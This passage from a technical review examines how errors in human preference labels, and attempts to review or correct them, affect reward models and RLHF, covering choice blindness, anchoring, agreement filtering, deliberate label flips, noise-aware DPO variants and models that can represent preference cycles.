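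Wu argues, correctly, that the training data end up the same whether annotators miss an error or notice it and keep quiet, but the two problems need different solutions. An annotator who notices an error may report it if the screen has a button for "this is not what I chose" and the instructions warn that some stored labels are wrong. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people were more likely to report swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Neither a button nor a warning will help much if the annotator has forgotten which response she preferred.

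A false reminder of an earlier choice can also change what people choose later. In Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 40 people chose between pairs of faces, explained and rated some of their choices, and then chose between the same pairs again. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time for ordinary pairs, but only 57% for pairs where the experimenter had swapped the photographs. The researchers picked the swapped pairs at random, so this is good evidence that the swaps caused the difference. But participants had also given reasons for choosing the wrong face and rated it, so simply seeing a wrong label might have less effect.

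### Anchoring and the wish to appear consistent

People's judgements tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. An annotator who sees that she chose response A may start by looking for what is good about A, find something, and stop. She may believe she has judged the pair again, although she has only looked for evidence in favour of A.

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, have long faced this problem. Many remind people of their previous answer before asking about their current situation. Jaeckle and Eckman (2019), in *Is that still the same?*, explain that panel surveys tend to record too much change, and that reminders reduce the number of false changes. But reminders can also preserve errors. In a German survey, a mistake led interviewers to remind some people of a false earlier answer about receiving a welfare benefit,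 and a large proportion confirmed it. People with complicated benefit histories were more likely to do so. Facts about their own lives should be easier for people to check than a preference between two chatbot answers.

An annotator may clearly see that B is better but confirm her earlier choice of A because she doesn't want to seem inconsistent or careless, especially if her pay depends on agreeing with her earlier labels. The lottery experiments could not rule out this motive even when participants were free to keep their contradictions. If the screen presents the old label as a colleague's, she has less reason to defend it, but it can still anchor her judgement.

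Developers could measure these effects by randomly varying how they display stored labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses a similar design for labels suggested by AI models. Some people label without help, while others see suggestions as a plain list, as a list attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the form. In a review, a developer could hide the old label, show it without saying whose it is, or show it as the annotator's own. If annotators confirm more wrong labels when they know the labels are their own, they likely do so because they want to appear consistent.

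Hiding the earlier label does not remove the effect of having chosen before. People tend to like an option more after choosing it. For decades it was unclear how much of this was caused by the choice itself, because people also choose what they already prefer. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies designed to avoid this problem, with 2,191 participants, and still found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The effect may be smaller for an annotator who labels hundreds of pairs and cares little about any of them, but it could make even blind repeat agreement somewhat too high.

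### What blind and open review can correct

Another hypothetical example shows the trade-off between blind and open review. Suppose an annotator labels 800 clear pairs and 200 close calls. She mislabels 100 of the clear pairs through slips and guesses at random on the close calls, getting 100 of those wrong, so 200 of her 1,000 labels are wrong. In blind review, she slips as often as before and guesses again on the close calls. In open review, she corrects the slips she notices and changes nothing else.

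| Type of review | Labels changed | Labels wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Blind, with the new answer replacing the old | 275 | 200 |
| Open, if she notices 60% of slips | 60 | 140 |
| Open, if she notices 9% of slips | 9 | 191 |
| Blind, followed by another look where the answers differ | about 138 | about 113 |

Replacing labels with blind second judgements again corrects nothing on balance. Open review does better, depending on how many slips the annotator notices, but it makes the labels look much more accurate than they are. If she confirms 94% of them, a developer who mistook that figure for repeat agreement would estimate an error rate of about 3%, when 14% of the labels are still wrong.

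The last row combines the two. The annotator first answers without seeing the old labels. Where her answers differ from them, she sees both answers, without knowing which came first, and decides between them. The figure is optimistic because it assumes that she always decides correctly on clear pairs and guesses on close calls. This method takes 1,275 judgements, but it also measures repeat agreement before she sees any earlier answer. It cannot improve the close calls, which the developer could record as ties.

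### A bias that passes every review

An annotator who always chooses the longer response will agree with herself perfectly on repeated pairs, and her preferences will contain no cycles. If the longer response is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs, 400 of her labels are wrong, and she won't change any of them in either blind or open review.

Another annotator without this bias could find many of the errors. If she judges the same pairs with an independent 20% chance of error, she will disagree with the stored labels on 440 pairs, and the stored label is wrong in 320 of those. A developer can test for the bias by adding a paragraph of repetition to some of the rejected responses and checking whether the annotator now prefers them.

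It is hard to tell how much of people's preference for longer answers is an error, because a longer answer may also be more useful. In the 2026 *PRISM-X* study, participants tended to like shorter answers less, but the answers differed in more than length. Wu found a weak correlation of 0.16 between a response's length and its score from a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels. This correlation reflects what the reward model learned, which may differ from the annotators' bias. Measuring the annotators' bias would require varying length while keeping the useful content the same.

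Position can also create a stable bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. It suggests that the second response may have left a stronger impression because annotators read it later, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. When annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, the second scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This is consistent with a real difference in quality, but the order could have influenced these ratings too. Randomising the order would separate the two explanations.

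### Agreement created by selection

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also shows how agreement can rise when a developer removes answers after collecting them. For each task, three to five annotators chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with no tie. They could also declare both responses invalid. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers to each task, so that outliers would not distort the result. They removed the 10% of tasks where these three answers were more than two points apart. For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be reduced to −1, 2 and 3, which are still four points apart, so the task would be removed.

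Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.489 to 0.843. The researchers also removed the 22% of tasks whose average rounded to zero, and kappa reached 0.878. They removed these tasks because they could not confidently estimate the true preference when annotators were widely split, and because averages near zero might add noise to training. This is a sensible reason to leave out a pair, especially if the annotators had no clear preference.

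But the higher kappa is not evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate, because the researchers selected answers for being similar. If five annotators each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, at least three would always give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement among random labels. With six options and fewer annotators, this selection still raises agreement, but by less.

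Selection can also remove the best judgement. If three annotators slightly prefer a fluent response and a fourth strongly prefers the other because she has spotted a false claim in the fluent one, dropping her judgement as an outlier raises agreement but leaves the wrong label in place. A fairer test would give the filtered tasks to new annotators and keep all their judgements. If their agreement were much higher than 0.489, the filtering would have selected tasks that people agree on.

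The same problem arises when annotators review a pair until their answers match. Final agreement will be 100% because the procedure allows no other result.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can also make answers fit a reward model better by changing how annotators answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one point for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules, then compared short stretches of play and chose the path they preferred.

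People can compare two paths by the points each has collected so far (partial return) or by how far each falls short of the best possible play (regret). A path that stops for coins may collect more points even if the other path takes a better route to the goal. An algorithm that assumes people count points will learn incorrectly from someone who judges the route.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one of these methods. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. To encourage counting points, for instance, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Another version of the game added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. In that version, they also tried to steer people towards a third method, expected return, which counts both the points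 collected and the prospects from where the path ends.

| Intervention | Target method | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it was worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
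| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Perhaps slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question, with tunnels | Expected return | Perhaps slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Unclear | Mixed |

The answers in the third column are based on statistical tests. For the last column, the researchers compared curves showing how often the learned reward led to near-optimal play. Displaying the number is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the reward the algorithm is supposed to learn. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

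Closer conformity did not guarantee a better learned reward. Training people to count points in the same game changed their answers but made the learned reward worse, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from partial return. They nevertheless conclude that all the training improved the learned reward. Training people to judge regret in a new game did improve it, without detectably changing their answers. The effect of a question's wording can also be hard to predict. In the game with tunnels, the wording meant to encourage expected return significantly moved answers towards regret.

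Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change how people express their underlying values but not the values themselves. This view is reasonable for their game, because the participants had learned the same scoring rules and "Which path do you prefer?" does not make clear whether to count points or judge decisions. A more precise question lets people report what they already know.

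Wu cites the same research as evidence that annotators construct preferences in response to wording and display. This reading is more worrying for preference labels, because an annotator comparing replies to a worried patient has no scoring rules to express. If a developer trains her to reward reassurance, her labels will become more predictable, but nobody can check whether they have become truer to her values. The game can't settle this, because the researchers supplied the values. They also note that their methods mainly concern sequences of decisions, whereas most language model training uses single responses, for which the methods largely coincide.

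One way to tell whether training corrects annotators' judgements or reshapes their preferences would be to train two groups to use different methods, and later ask both which finished outcomes they want. If the groups still want the same outcomes, the training probably changed only how they answer comparisons. If they want different ones, it has also changed what they want. A project that rewords its instructions between the first labels and the review faces the same uncertainty, since the old and new labels may differ only because annotators were answering different questions.

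### Which answer should count after a change of mind

The annotator who changed her mind about the worried patient might have firmly preferred the reassuring reply in March and just as firmly preferred the blunt one in September.

The best argument for the annotator's March answer is that the developer's process could not have caused it. By September she has read hundreds of model responses, followed revised instructions and perhaps seen her old labels. If developers always use the later answer, they can change what people approve of and then record that approval as evidence that the model is good. This argument is strongest when her view moved towards what the model already does, and weaker when something outside the project, such as a relative's illness, changed her mind.

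One reason to prefer the September answer is that she can now compare both views from experience, while in March she knew only one. If she can explain what she learned, such as that patients who hear the odds make better plans, using the old label would ignore a reason she accepts. The model will also serve people from now on, so there is little point in training it on a view she has given up.

Keeping both answers, with their dates, preserves the most information. Johansson and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Chen and Risen, note that a series of answers is usually more informative than a single one. But that reasoning assumes a stable preference behind the noise. If the developer averages the two labels, the pair becomes a 50–50 tie, even though this annotator was never indifferent. Keeping both therefore works best when the reward model can use the date or the circumstances, or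 when her view varies from day to day rather than having changed permanently.

The argument for using neither label is that she may have changed her answer because the prompt left out a detail. Some patients want reassurance and others want the odds. If the prompt doesn't show which kind of patient is asking, she may have pictured one in March and the other in September. It would then be better to add the missing detail and collect new labels than to choose between the old ones. Wu similarly recommends having annotators state their criteria before they choose. However, discarding every reversed label would remove many of the hard moral questions on which people change their minds for good reasons.

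An annotator's later answer is most credible when she can name the fact or argument that changed her mind and she gives the same answer again in a blind review. If her view changed only after the developer showed her a label or trained her to use a particular rule, her earlier answer is the safer record of what she wanted.

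## What label errors and their correction do to a reward model

Reviewing labels is worthwhile only if it leads to a better reward model and therefore a better language model. How much it helps depends on the kind of errors it removes. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between the reward model's scores for responses, whereas errors that depend on the content of the responses can put those scores in the wrong order.

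### How random errors shrink the margin

Suppose a share P of annotators prefer response A to response B, and each label has an independent chance e of recording the opposite choice. A then wins a label either because the annotator preferred A and the label is right, or because she preferred B and the label is wrong. This gives

observed rate = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

With e at 20%, a true rate of 90% appears as 74% in the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rate of 90% corresponds to a score difference of 2.20, and 74% to 1.05. A reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would therefore learn less than half the true difference. The table applies the same calculation to other rates. These figures are a worked example rather than a published result. They assume that e is the same for every pair and covers only mistakes, since P already includes differences in taste.

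| True rate for A | Observed rate | True score difference | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Large differences shrink the most. Even a unanimous preference would appear as 80%, so no learned difference can exceed 1.39.

Label errors don't change the order of the responses if e is below 50%, because the observed rate is then above 50% whenever the true rate is. Some uses of a reward model depend only on this order. For example, a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score will make the same choice with any scores that are in the right order. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict probabilities accurately.

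The size of the differences does matter in reinforcement learning, where developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling this penalty, so the language model learns less from the same preferences. A developer could only roughly compensate by reducing the penalty, because errors don't shrink all differences by the same factor. Small differences are also harder to distinguish from chance. By the earlier rough rule for valuing noisy labels, a developer with 20% of labels wrong needs about 2.8 times as many labels to learn a small difference equally well.

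### How errors can reverse the order

Error rates that vary between pairs can change how a reward model ranks responses, even when they all stay well below 50%. Suppose that, without label errors, annotators would prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, so A is the best of the three. A is a long technical answer, and 20% of the labels comparing it with C are wrong, while the labels comparing B with C contain no errors. A then beats C in 74% of labels, and B beats C in 80%. If nobody has compared A with B directly, the reward model will score B higher than A.

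An error that favours one side can also reverse a direct comparison. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the shorter of two replies, but 40% of them mistakenly label the longer one as better, perhaps because it looks more thorough. Only 5% of the other annotators make the opposite mistake. The shorter reply then wins just 43.5% of the labels (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05), although fewer than 30% of the labels are wrong. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

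Error rates probably vary from pair to pair. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are closer in value. They calculate that if both responses come from one language model and their values follow a bell curve, annotators at one skill level label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread of the values raises this to 77.8% for the same annotators. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts a pair in which one response clearly fails to follow the instructions with a pair in which the choice depends on how much emotional validation a reply should offer. Annotators will nearly always agree on the first pair but often differ on the second, though not every difference is an error.

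People can disagree with the intended answer more than half the time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the programmed reward in two datasets from a simulated robot hand and found that they disagreed in 60% of cases in one and 55% in the other. Random guessing would produce 50% disagreement, so unless the excess is chance, the annotators were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward. Asking the same question again would not correct that, but clearer instructions might.

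### Why test accuracy is hard to read

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it predicts labels held out of training, but those labels contain errors too. In another worked example, a reward model picks the better response 90% of the time, and 20% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model matches a label when both are right (72% of pairs) or both are wrong (2%), so it scores 74%, while a perfect model would score 80%.

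If people then clean the test set until 5% of its labels are wrong, the same model's score rises 12 points to 86%. A developer who corrected the training and test labels together might credit this rise to better training, although the model had not changed. If the test labels stay noisy, the score understates any real improvement. Raising the true accuracy from 80% to 90% would raise the score only from 68% to 74%.

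Errors that the model shares with the test labels raise its measured accuracy. If annotators always choose the longer response and are right 80% of the time, a model that has learned to do this scores 100% against their labels. Its score falls to 80% when the labels are corrected. It is therefore safer to score the old and new reward models on the same test set, checked by people other than the original annotators.

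Even a fair comparison of accuracy may not predict how good the language model will be. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests two versions of a training method that adapts the margin to each pair. When the researchers added label noise, one version's accuracy rose slightly, but its answers won fewer comparisons. They suggest the noise kept this version from overfitting to weak preferences.

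### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu ran the most detailed recent experiment on random errors, in the same study that swapped people's choices. Wu reversed the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting labels. Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times in each condition and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) three times, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

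According to curves fitted to the results, the average reward margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Wu regards this as a hidden danger because a fall of 0.9 points would be unlikely to trigger a quality check.

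Random flips shrink margins without changing the order of the responses, which helps explain the gap between margin and accuracy. By the formula above, flipping 25% of labels should cut any margin at least in half, and clear preferences should lose half their margin at lower rates. The smaller model's halving rate of 16.3% fits this, but the larger model's 32.6% does not. One possible reason is that the fitted curve had no data between 30% and 50%. Another is that each model was trained on the data only once, which may have been too little for the margins to reach their full size.

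The accuracy figures do not show all the changes. The model trained with 10% of labels flipped disagreed with the model trained on unaltered labels on about 11% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from matching the label to contradicting it, and about 5% the other way. Some of these changes are probably unrelated to the flips, because two training runs on identical labels also differ. The models also came to rely more on length, with the correlation between a response's length and its score rising from 0.16 with no flips to 0.29 with 30%.

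Wu also compared flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the highest margins and on the 30% with the lowest. Flipping the high-margin pairs left most of the reward signal intact, whereas flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the preferred response changed on 23% of test pairs after the high-margin flips and 40% after the low-margin flips. Wu concludes that errors on close calls are especially harmful. People are also most likely to make errors on these pairs.

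That conclusion needs some caution because Wu reversed every label in the low-margin group, whereas an annotator who can't decide between two responses picks the worse one only about half the time. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that flipping the lowest-margin fifth of the same dataset improved training. Both could be true if Wu ranked pairs by absolute margin and so flipped pairs whose responses scored almost equally, while the earlier study flipped pairs with clearly negative margins.

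The original labels already contained errors, so even the 0% condition included some wrong labels. Wu puts their error rate at 10–15%, citing agreement of about 63% between researchers and annotators. The formula for repeat agreement gives an error rate of about 24.5% if both groups err equally often and independently. If the researchers were always right, the rate would be 37%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset. If the true rate was 24.5%, the smaller model's margins halved when about 33% of all labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 41%.

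The same results give a rough idea of what correction might achieve. Reducing random errors from 20% to 10% would raise the learned reward difference for a 90% preference from 1.05 to 1.52, but Wu's models were only 1.6 points more accurate with 10% flips than with 20%. A review could therefore succeed in removing random errors and still leave test accuracy almost unchanged.

### What happens to the language model

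Wu tested whether weaker reward models choose worse answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected from 1 to 64 of these responses, and the reward model trained on the unaltered labels scored the selections. When that model also made the selections, the score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%.

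This test exaggerates the advantage of the original labels because the reward model trained on them was also the judge. Any other reward model lost points whenever it disagreed with the judge, even if its choice was better. The test shows that random flips move choices away from those of the original model, but people would have to compare the selected answers to show whether the flips made them worse. Wu also found that every reward model, including the one trained on 50% flips, gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. That would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually larger than the highest of two. A rising score during selection is not evidence that the answers are improving.

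In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random. Accuracy fell little on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. About half of random labels are still correct, so randomising half the labels is closer to 25% flips than to 50%. Wu measured a smaller fall, 4.5 points at 30% flips. But if 24.5% of Wu's test labels were wrong, they would hide almost half of any true fall, and the real loss would be about 9 points, close to the 8.6 points here. The models and data differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

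Training with answer keys gives less reason to think a little noise is harmless. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained language models on problems whose answers a program can check, and made some of the keys wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with measurable losses at 20–30%. Answer keys differ from preference labels, though, and a wrong key gives the same false feedback every time the model attempts that problem, so the errors don't average out.

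Real labelling errors can also be far less random than these. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting the affected ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

### When correction makes labels too firm

Some disagreement between annotators is worth keeping. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how agreement affects reward models, using an older dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement varied greatly from pair to pair. Twenty-two annotators split 11–11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip, but on another pair all 22 chose the same summary. The researchers drew four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with high agreement,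 one with low agreement, one with a spread of levels, and one selected at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

The low-agreement set produced by far the least accurate model, as one would expect if many of its labels were close to random. The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate model, ahead of the high-agreement set. Gooding and Mansoor also compared these two models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model's scores correlated better with factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35), while the mixed-set model's correlated better with relevance (0.74 against 0.51). Clear pairs may help a reward model recognise obvious faults, while harder pairs help it make finer distinctions. The sets contained different summaries, however, so agreement may not be the only cause of these differences.

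In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model only on the clearest pairs in HH-RLHF, the tenth with the highest margins. The model quickly fit those labels, but its errors on new pairs grew, a sign of overfitting.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains one way this can happen. If annotators choose A over B 55% of the time, the reward model learns that A is slightly better, with a score difference of 0.20. If a review then pressures them to be consistent and 95% of the labels favour A, the fitted difference rises to 2.94, which is larger than the 2.20 for a pair on which 90% of annotators freely agree. A language model trained on these scores would be rewarded more for a trivial improvement in style than for a correction that most people care about. If all the labels favoured A, no finite difference would fit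 them perfectly, and the scores would keep moving apart for as long as training continued. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Azar and others about such overfitting in DPO when preferences are deterministic.

A common filter has a similar effect. If a developer asks two annotators about every pair and keeps only the pairs on which they agree, A's share of the remaining labels is

P² / (P² + (1 − P)²)

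Under the Bradley–Terry model, keeping only comparisons whose two answers agree doubles every score difference, assuming the answers are independent. For example, a preference of 80% becomes 94%, and its score difference rises from 1.39 to 2.77. Whether this improves the reward model depends on why annotators disagreed. If 90% of them prefer A but a 20% error rate makes this look like 74%, the filter raises the learned difference from 1.05 to 2.09, close to the true 2.20. If 74% of them really do prefer A, the filter makes the difference twice as large as it should be.

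### Labels as probabilities

A developer can avoid this overconfidence by giving the reward model a probability instead of a firm choice. If p is the probability the reward model gives to the chosen response, and α is the probability that this response is really better, the training loss for the pair is

loss = −[α log p + (1 − α) log(1 − p)]

The loss is smallest when p equals α. With α at 80%, the score difference settles at 1.39 instead of continuing to grow. An ordinary label has an α of 1.

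Wang and colleagues calculate α by applying the logistic function to the average margin of ten reward models. The reply "That's a tough one" has a margin of −5.86, which gives an α of about 0.3% and almost reverses the label. In another pair, a user asks for an outdoor running routine and both responses ask what kind. The margin is 0.0027, so α is almost exactly 50% and the pair becomes a tie. The researchers report more stable reinforcement learning and better final results.

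These probabilities inherit any bias in the labels used to train the ten models, such as a preference for longer answers. Repeated human judgements of the same pair would be a better source because they show directly whether people waver, though not whether they share a bias.

### A loss that expects errors

Another approach leaves the labels alone and builds the chance of an error into training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability ε for each pair and use the loss

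loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The expression in square brackets is the formula for the observed rate from the start of this section. The model still learns p, the true preference, but the loss compares the label with the value p would have after the flips. Xu and colleagues apply this approach to DPO and call the result FA-DPO.

The change matters most when the model strongly disagrees with a label. If the model gives the labelled choice a probability of only 1%, ordinary training pushes it towards the label with a weight of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε at 20%, the weight falls to about 0.03, because the label is now much more likely to be a mistake than a correct judgement. At an ε of 50% the pair has no influence, and above that training pushes the model away from the label.

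The program estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the reward margin. This is the weakest part of the method, because ε cannot be determined from the choices alone. An observed rate of 74% could come from a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped or from a 74% preference with none flipped. The paper's two proofs don't remove this difficulty, because each assumes that either the flip probabilities or the preferences are correct and shows that the method then finds the other.

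The table compares ordinary DPO with FA-DPO on Pythia-1B, a small language model. Each cell gives the accuracy on unflipped test labels, followed by the win rate against the model before preference training, both in per cent. An AI model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win.

| Dataset | Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2 / 67.0 | 58.6 / 56.4 | 51.9 / 64.4 |
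| | FA-DPO | 73.1 / 66.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| HH Golden | DPO | 98.9 / 87.0 | 83.5 / 30.0 | 58.6 / 26.9 |
| | FA-DPO | 99.6 / 88.7 | 98.1 / 82.9 | 98.8 / 78.6 |

FA-DPO clearly does better than ordinary DPO when flips are added. It also did better with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Ordinary DPO's accuracy was again a poor guide to its win rate. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels reduced its accuracy almost to chance but its win rate by less than three points. On HH Golden, flipping 10% reduced its accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, while its win rate fell from 87% to 34%.

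However, the simulated flips were unusually easy to find. The researchers scored each pair with a simple formula based on features such as length and flipped every pair above a threshold, and FA-DPO used length to look for the flips. More flips gave it more examples of the pattern, which could explain why its accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 30% flips (71.0%) than with 10% (67.2%). Human mistakes are unlikely to follow such a simple rule, so the results without added flips are more relevant to ordinary datasets. In those results, FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate on UltraFeedback than the best competing method, but its win rate was no better.

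A random audit can supply the information such a loss lacks by showing how often labels are wrong for long answers, technical questions or close calls. *CleanRM* takes a related approach, learning from a large set of noisy labels and a few clean ones. But a better loss may not make up for bad data. In the experiments with wrong answer keys, every improved algorithm trained with 50% noise did 3.1–7.3% worse than a standard algorithm trained on clean data.

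### Models that can represent cycles

Correcting mistakes does not help if the preferences really are cyclic, because no single set of scores can then match them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model that gives each response several numbers instead of one. In its simplest form, response A has two numbers, x and y, and so does B. The score for A over B is

s(A over B) = x_A y_B − y_A x_B

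A logistic function turns this score into a probability, as before. If y is the same positive constant for every response, the formula reduces to a difference between ordinary scores, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

Each response can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (x, y). A response beats every other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next. If the square of their length is 1.6, each beats the next 80% of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

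On the paper's four artificial datasets of cycles, the general model was right on 100% of comparisons and a Bradley–Terry model on 50% to 62.9%. Any ranking must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong, so a Bradley–Terry model could score at most 66.7%, though the paper likens its results to random guessing. The test comparisons also came from the training dataset. On RewardBench, which does not consist of cycles, the general model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. The extra flexibility may have helped there for reasons unrelated to cycles.

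The effect on language models is mixed. After three rounds of training, the models that had learned from the general model won more comparisons, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores in all four settings. They also wrote longer answers, by more than half in one setting, and did worse in all four once the evaluation adjusted for length.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a 2026 successor, points out a gap in the general model. Suppose a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle. Their arrows would all have to lie within half a turn of the fourth one, but the arrows in a cycle spread around the whole circle. Adding more numbers solves this particular case, but the paper proves that for any fixed quantity of numbers, some cycle still leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. The proposed solution adds an ordinary score difference to the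 cyclic term:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

A response that is better than all the others can then have a high r. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark, this model averaged 57.6% with the smaller base model, against 56.4% for the best general model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger base model, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for both of the others. These gains are small compared with the effect of minor design choices. In one version with the larger base model, removing a constraint that was meant to help raised the average by 0.6 points.

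Random errors alone produce some cycles, and none of these models can distinguish those from real ones. A model flexible enough to represent cycles can therefore learn the false ones too. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent cycles, which is partly an advantage when labels are noisy. A developer who wants to allow for cycles should first check that they recur when the same people judge the same comparisons again.
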